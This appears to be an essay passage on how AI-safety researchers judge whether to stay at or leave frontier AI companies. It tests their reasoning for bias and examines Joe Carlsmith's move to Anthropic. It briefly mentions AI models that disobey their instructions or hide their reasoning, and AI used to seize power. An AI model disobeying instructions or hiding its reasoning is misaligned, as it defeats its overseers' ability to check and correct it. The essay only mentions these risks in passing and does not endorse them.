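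Unhappy staff often leave quietly. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He thought those who had left were "sort of individually giving up". Only a few of them explained their reasons publicly, so most of what is known about the others' motives is his impression.

The record also leaves out people who became less worried about AI. A safety researcher who decides that AI isn't very dangerous has lost her reason to do safety work, but she can keep her job or move to a product team without writing a letter about it. So these letters can't show whether working at an AI company makes people more or less worried.

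People who have acted on their doubts may also remember those doubts as stronger than they were. Earlier records help to check their memories. Kokotajlo's 2026 account of leaders who agreed and did nothing matches what he told the New York Times in June 2024, that Altman had accepted his advice to "pivot to safety" but little had changed. Sharma wrote his letter before he left, though a farewell to colleagues is likely to be kinder than a private diary. Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, so outsiders have nothing to compare his story with.

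Leaving can create dissonance just as staying can, because someone who has given up a good job will feel better if they believe it was bad. Zarkesh's letter fits this pattern, since he says his conviction grew much stronger in the three months after he left. But it could have grown for other reasons. He had hundreds of conversations with safety researchers, journalists and people at rival companies, and may have learned things that nobody at Anthropic would have told him. OpenAI also gave him better reasons to trust it during those months, when Altman backed a slowdown and the company published figures on how well its models predict text, which AI companies usually keep secret. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but admits that OpenAI may favour a limit based on those figures because it would benefit from one.

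His account of his own motivated reasoning calls for the same caution. Admitting it reflects badly on him, which makes it more believable. But anyone who changes his mind has to explain his old view, and "I was biased" is an easy explanation. He might have reasoned well from the evidence he had at Anthropic.

Former staff also can't say everything they know. Sharma refers readers to two documents he wrote at Anthropic, one about internal transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. His public criticism may be vague because the specifics are in those documents. When people leaving OpenAI could still lose their shares by speaking, those who spoke freely were mostly willing to take that risk. The disputed dismissals of October 2026 may keep others quiet. The three researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to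 KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

People who leave may have new interests to defend. Benton has joined an organisation that checks AI companies, and he argues that independent checks are essential. Brundage, who founded an auditing organisation, says companies shouldn't assess their own work. Both may have chosen their new work because they already believed in it, and the same may be true of safety staff at AI companies.

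The accounts are also not independent of one another. Benton had already planned to explain his departure, but wrote when he did because Coxon had just resigned. Robinson called his own resignation "something of a cliché" and said he was joining a parade of former colleagues. Several former staff blame the race between companies, but those who left later had read the earlier explanations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached that view alone.

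Outsiders can check what former staff say about a company more easily than what they say about their own thinking. Zarkesh, for example, claims that Anthropic sets a very high bar for anything that might make it lose its lead. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause and to its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its model Mythos, strictly filtering biological questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both sets of examples are compatible with Zarkesh's claim, because some decisions can still clear a high bar. Testing the claim properly would require knowing which safety measures Anthropic considered and turned down, and those records are inside the company.

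## Telling sound reasons from psychological defence

Zarkesh says he saw how far his own reasoning had been motivated only after he left Anthropic. Maya still works at her company and would like to know now whether her reasons are sound, as might a colleague. Five questions can help, although most of them test whether a reason is what keeps someone in a job, not whether it is a good one. Helen's managers file her reports unread, yet she would do well on several of the questions because she would leave if she found out.

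### Does the conclusion move when a premise fails?

Suppose Maya says she stays at her company because it has promised to pause if it can't make its next model safe. If the company then drops the promise, she should become less sure about staying. If she is just as sure as before and has a new reason within days, the promise probably wasn't why she stayed.

Anthropic's new scaling policy has given some of its staff a chance to try this on themselves. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

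Someone with three good reasons to stay can lose one and still be right to stay. Maya can allow for this by writing down beforehand how much each reason matters. Suppose she is 80% sure that her staying does good. She expects to be 65% sure if her company stops being more careful than its rivals, and 40% sure if she also loses access to unreleased models. If both happen and she still says 80%, her stated reasons weren't supporting her conclusion. She could also avoid this result by denying that a reason has failed, so it's better if a colleague judges whether it has.

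The question also applies to people who leave. Coxon resigned partly because he had stopped expecting governments to deal with the danger in time. If they passed strict laws next spring, his view of working at these companies should improve.

### Did she write down tripwires and keep to them?

A tripwire is a condition, written down in advance, under which a person will leave or object. Joseph Rotblat had something close to one, since he asked to leave the Manhattan Project once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Tripwires help against gradual change. A researcher might refuse today to work on a model that hides its reasoning, but agree to it in three years after a dozen smaller steps.

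"I'll leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" doesn't help much, because Maya will have to decide what "seriously" means when she has the most to lose. "I'll resign within 30 days if the company releases a model after my team has advised against it in writing" is much better. She should give a dated copy to someone who will remember it.

The company's own rules are a poor test for when to resign. thezvi points out that Anthropic can change its new policy at any time. An employee who promises to resign if the company breaks the policy may never have to, because the company can change the policy first.

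Maya can cheat by choosing a condition that she knows will never occur. She may also be right to ignore a tripwire, for example if her team advised against a release because of a fault that engineers then fixed. Timing helps to separate a sensible revision from an excuse. She can reasonably revise a tripwire while nothing is close to setting it off, but once something is, she should need the agreement of the person who holds the copy.

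### Would she accept the argument from a rival's employee?

Maya can test her argument by imagining a researcher at a rival company using it to justify staying there. If "better us than a less careful company" persuades her only when "us" is her own company, she is probably relying on loyalty, unless she can name a difference between the companies that an outsider could check.

Companies differ, so Maya may be right to reject the rival's version of the argument. But she could also do well on this test by accepting the argument from safety staff at any company, however reckless. She would then be consistent, but she couldn't use it to decide which companies to avoid. She should try to describe a company where the argument would fail.

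A critic who dismisses safety staff because of their pay can do the same exercise by asking whether he would dismiss a campaigner because of her donors if he agreed with her.

### Would she advise a stranger to take the job at ordinary pay?

Maya could ask herself whether she would advise a stranger to take her job without any shares, if the stranger had Maya's skills, had no friends at the company and could earn the same salary at a university. The stranger's choice wouldn't be affected by money, friendships or the years Maya has already put in. If Maya would advise her against the job, those three things are probably part of why Maya stays.

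A yes is harder to interpret. Tom stays for his unvested shares, but he could honestly recommend the job because his work is useful. The question can identify people whose stated reason isn't good enough by itself, but not people who have a good reason and stay for a different one. Someone with a sound reason to stay may also answer no. Maya, for example, may know things about the company that a newcomer would take years to learn. If she gives away most of her pay, her donations are also part of the good she does, but the question leaves them out.

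Maya risks nothing by giving hypothetical advice, so a colleague could look at what she has told real applicants. If ten people have asked her about joining and she has encouraged all ten, she may be acting as a recruiter.

For those who leave, the question is whether they gained by it. Coxon gave up his unvested shares, so money can't explain his timing. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios, but he could hardly have counted on that much attention. What he gained or lost doesn't show whether he was right about the danger.

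### Does the reason make a prediction that could fail?

Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg columnist who complained that nothing can make Anthropic stop, calls its rationale "unfalsifiable circular logic" (Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*). Her complaint is fair if Anthropic would treat a rival speeding up as a reason to hurry and a rival slowing down as a chance to extend its lead. But Amodei's version of the argument can be tested, because he predicts that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI's promise to match the embedded evaluators is evidence for his argument, though several years in which nobody copied anything would be evidence against it.

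Maya can make a prediction about her own influence. She expects her company to adopt about 60% of her team's recommendations if it listens to the team, and about 20% if it doesn't. Over the next year, the team makes five recommendations and the company adopts one. If she began 80% sure that the company listens, she should now be about 43% sure. She has to choose the figures before the year starts, or she may decide afterwards that she had expected one in five all along.

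Maya can't test whether her work helps by predicting whether humanity will go extinct. If her work lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9%, the outcome will almost certainly be the same with or without her, so survival won't show that she helped. She has to predict smaller results, but those can turn out well even if the larger project fails, just as a nuclear test could succeed without showing that deterrence works.

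### What research says about the remedies

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of reducing bias. They ran one experiment on how people judge evidence about the death penalty and another on how people test their impressions of somebody's personality. They asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite. In the first experiment, this meant asking themselves, while reading a study, whether they would have rated it the same if it had reached the other conclusion. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to be fair did. It is much like asking whether you would accept an argument from a rival's employee.

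Considering the opposite works on experts, though not completely. An expert's estimate tends to move towards a figure suggested beforehand, but Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that the suggestion had less effect on experts who listed arguments against it. Mondaq's *Do lawyers experience unconscious bias in evaluating client positions* reports that lawyers who considered the other side's case lowered their estimates of their chances somewhat. The two sides' estimates still added up to more than 100%, because the lawyers wouldn't move far from their first figures. Maya should therefore consider the opposite before she settles on an answer.

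Maya also shouldn't try to think of too many objections. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people how a past event could have turned out differently. People asked for ten ways became surer that the actual outcome had been likely than people asked for two, apparently because ten were hard to think of. She could write down her two or three strongest objections, or ask a critic to write them for her.

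Having to explain a decision to someone else can improve the decision, but only under narrow conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve people's judgement. It helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect, whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In their 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock added that the audience should care more about how people reach a decision than about which one they reach. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

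Workplaces seldom meet these conditions. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information the people they answered to would accept, even if other information was more accurate. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) likewise calls accountability "no panacea".

Maya knows what her manager thinks, and she has already taken the job. To get closer to Tetlock's conditions, she could set a date for reconsidering, preferably before a large block of her shares vests, and have three people question her then. A friend could choose people she respects and not tell her their views. The three should ask how she weighed the evidence, and she should be free to change last year's answer without having to apologise for it.

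People are bad at noticing their own bias. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that students thought they were less prone to a range of biases than the average American or their own classmates, a tendency the researchers called the bias blind spot. In another experiment, most people who had rated themselves above average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading that people tend to flatter themselves. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot.

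Pronin's explanation is that we judge other people's bias by what they do but look for our own by examining our thoughts, where it is seldom visible. Maya can therefore examine her reasoning, honestly conclude that her shares have not influenced it, and be wrong. This limits what she can learn from questions she marks herself, so written records and other people's judgements matter. But a colleague who likes working with her has a reason to mark her generously, and a critic of the company is also prone to missing their own bias.

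No known study has tried these remedies on people deciding whether to keep a job.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Few people have explained such a decision as fully as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the James Carlsmith of the one-dollar experiment). He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. He gave his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

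Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part. He doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. As he sees it, the present hope is to get lucky, or to have AI systems solve the problem in a hurry when people can't reliably check their work. He writes that in a wiser world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build superintelligence with what is currently known. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk, and the only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it anyway.

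He still thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world. A frontier company can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the strongest models, setting an example to the industry and supporting good regulation. He expects Anthropic to be unusually likely to do these things, and thinks their value outweighs the harm of its contribution to the AI race. The argument "better us than a less careful company" depends on this comparison. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that anyone who imagines this must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and admits he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

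Whether Anthropic does good overall is "not a decisive crux" for Carlsmith in deciding to take the job, provided that his own work there would do good. He accepts that, as a first approximation, someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to make it more effective at doing harm, but a particular person's work can still have the opposite effect. He knows people who work on AI safety inside institutions that he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there.

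He also considers the possibility that people who reason alike are in effect choosing together, as Maya and her forty colleagues might be. For companies, he answers that some developers intend to race whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs, and they would continue if Anthropic stopped alone. For individuals, he says he won't work through the calculation, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows are doing the right thing.

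This is the weakest step in his argument. His point about reckless developers doesn't apply to worried safety researchers, who are the most likely to reason as he does. He agrees that the concentration of such people at Anthropic is a problem, because it may encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise the company. He adds to that concentration anyway, because he thinks this particular job suits him better there than elsewhere.

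Others object that the job may not matter much, because most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't fix that. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he thinks that a model could also do great harm while obeying, and that the content of the instructions affects other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

### How his reasons do on the tests

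He does well when asked about a rival's employee, because he grants safety staff at more harmful institutions the same excuse he uses himself. He explains that he prefers Anthropic for its attitude to safety and because its values are closer to his own. He also admits that "someone else will build it" can be a bad excuse, for example when the speaker just wants to be part of the action. But the post doesn't describe a safety job that someone like him should refuse.

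It would take a lot to change his conclusion. On his account, he might still be right to work at Anthropic even if the company turned out to be harmful, and if writing the constitution didn't suit him, other projects there might. He said all this before he started, so nobody can accuse him of inventing new reasons later. But his reasoning also means that bad news about Anthropic isn't enough by itself to show that he should leave. His conclusion does depend on two premises, that his own work does good and that he couldn't do more good elsewhere. He declines to explain his thinking about the second, although he says that a better opportunity is the most likely reason he would leave.

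His clearest test for whether to leave concerns his freedom to write. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. But he set no number or date, so only he can say whether this has happened.

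Carlsmith is vaguer about the company. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Michael Dickens, commenting on the post, asked what conditions would justify dropping out. Carlsmith doesn't specify them in the post, or say whether he would resign if the time came and Anthropic carried on.

Because he accepted equity, outsiders can't tell whether he would have taken the job at ordinary pay. He has said openly that he values the money for his own freedom and his family, as well as for what he could donate. In his favour, he doesn't recommend Anthropic to everyone, and tells safety researchers to think hard about whether they would be more useful at a non-profit, in government or at another company.

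If Carlsmith's reasons are right, Anthropic should be unusually likely to do the useful things he lists. The record so far is mixed. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Zvi reproduces, also includes an in-house chip team and deals for $500 billion of computing power. In his reply, Amodei also mentions backing SB 53, a California AI safety law, supporting export controls and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Carlsmith never said how many good actions he expected or by when, so neither list can prove him wrong. But he warned against relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would cripple it commercially, and the company's decision to drop its promise to pause fits that warning.

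### A case for not joining?

Greg Colbourn commented that Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He quoted many of Carlsmith's own concerns, called Carlsmith's replies to them much weaker, and suggested that Carlsmith knew "deep down" that taking the job was wrong. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell answered that Carlsmith more likely just disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections and replies were. Chappell said he was inclined to side with Carlsmith and had no personal stake in the matter.

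Chappell's explanation is simpler, and the post can't show what Carlsmith knows deep down. A person who is making excuses usually omits or weakens the best objections, and Carlsmith states them forcefully enough for a critic to use them against him. But his candour doesn't prove that his decision was sound. He published the post after leaving his old job and just before starting the new one, too late for the kind of accountability Tetlock recommends. It is also easy to admit an objection that was never going to change the decision.

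Colbourn made a better point in his next comment, which said that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, for instance as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking an international treaty. That isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith does discuss whether people who want to restrain AI should work outside the companies, and concludes that outside isn't always better. But he discusses this for safety researchers in general. He chose not to publish his comparison of how much good he himself would do inside and outside, which matters more to his decision than most of the objections Colbourn quoted.

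### What he has written since

Carlsmith has kept publishing about AI, and his Substack lists two essays and two transcripts of talks on the subject between mid-December 2025 and 9 April 2026. By then he had also helped to write Claude's constitution.

Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) is a fair test of his freedom to write, since it argues for limits on companies like his employer, Anthropic. He says it should be illegal for a company to proceed with AI that could kill everyone until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required much less. Outsiders can't see whether he left anything out, but his tripwire about writing doesn't seem to have gone off by that spring.

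The essay also examines the justification he had called the only viable one. In his example, two countries are deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 60% if your rival builds it first and 50% if you do, so if you are sure that your rival will rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if neither rushes, the risk is only 10%, and rushing alone would raise it to 50%. Each side then does best by going slowly as long as the other does, and assuming that the other will rush can cause the race both wanted to avoid. He adds that real governments and companies may not behave like this, since some don't believe in the danger and would rush anyway.

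In the same essay he says that an actor might drop out of the race because continuing is too risky, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to. These reasons partly answer Dickens, but they don't provide a threshold that an outsider could check.

Carlsmith has given no known account of how the job has turned out. If he writes one, it would be most useful for him to say which parts of the constitution would be different if someone else had done his job.
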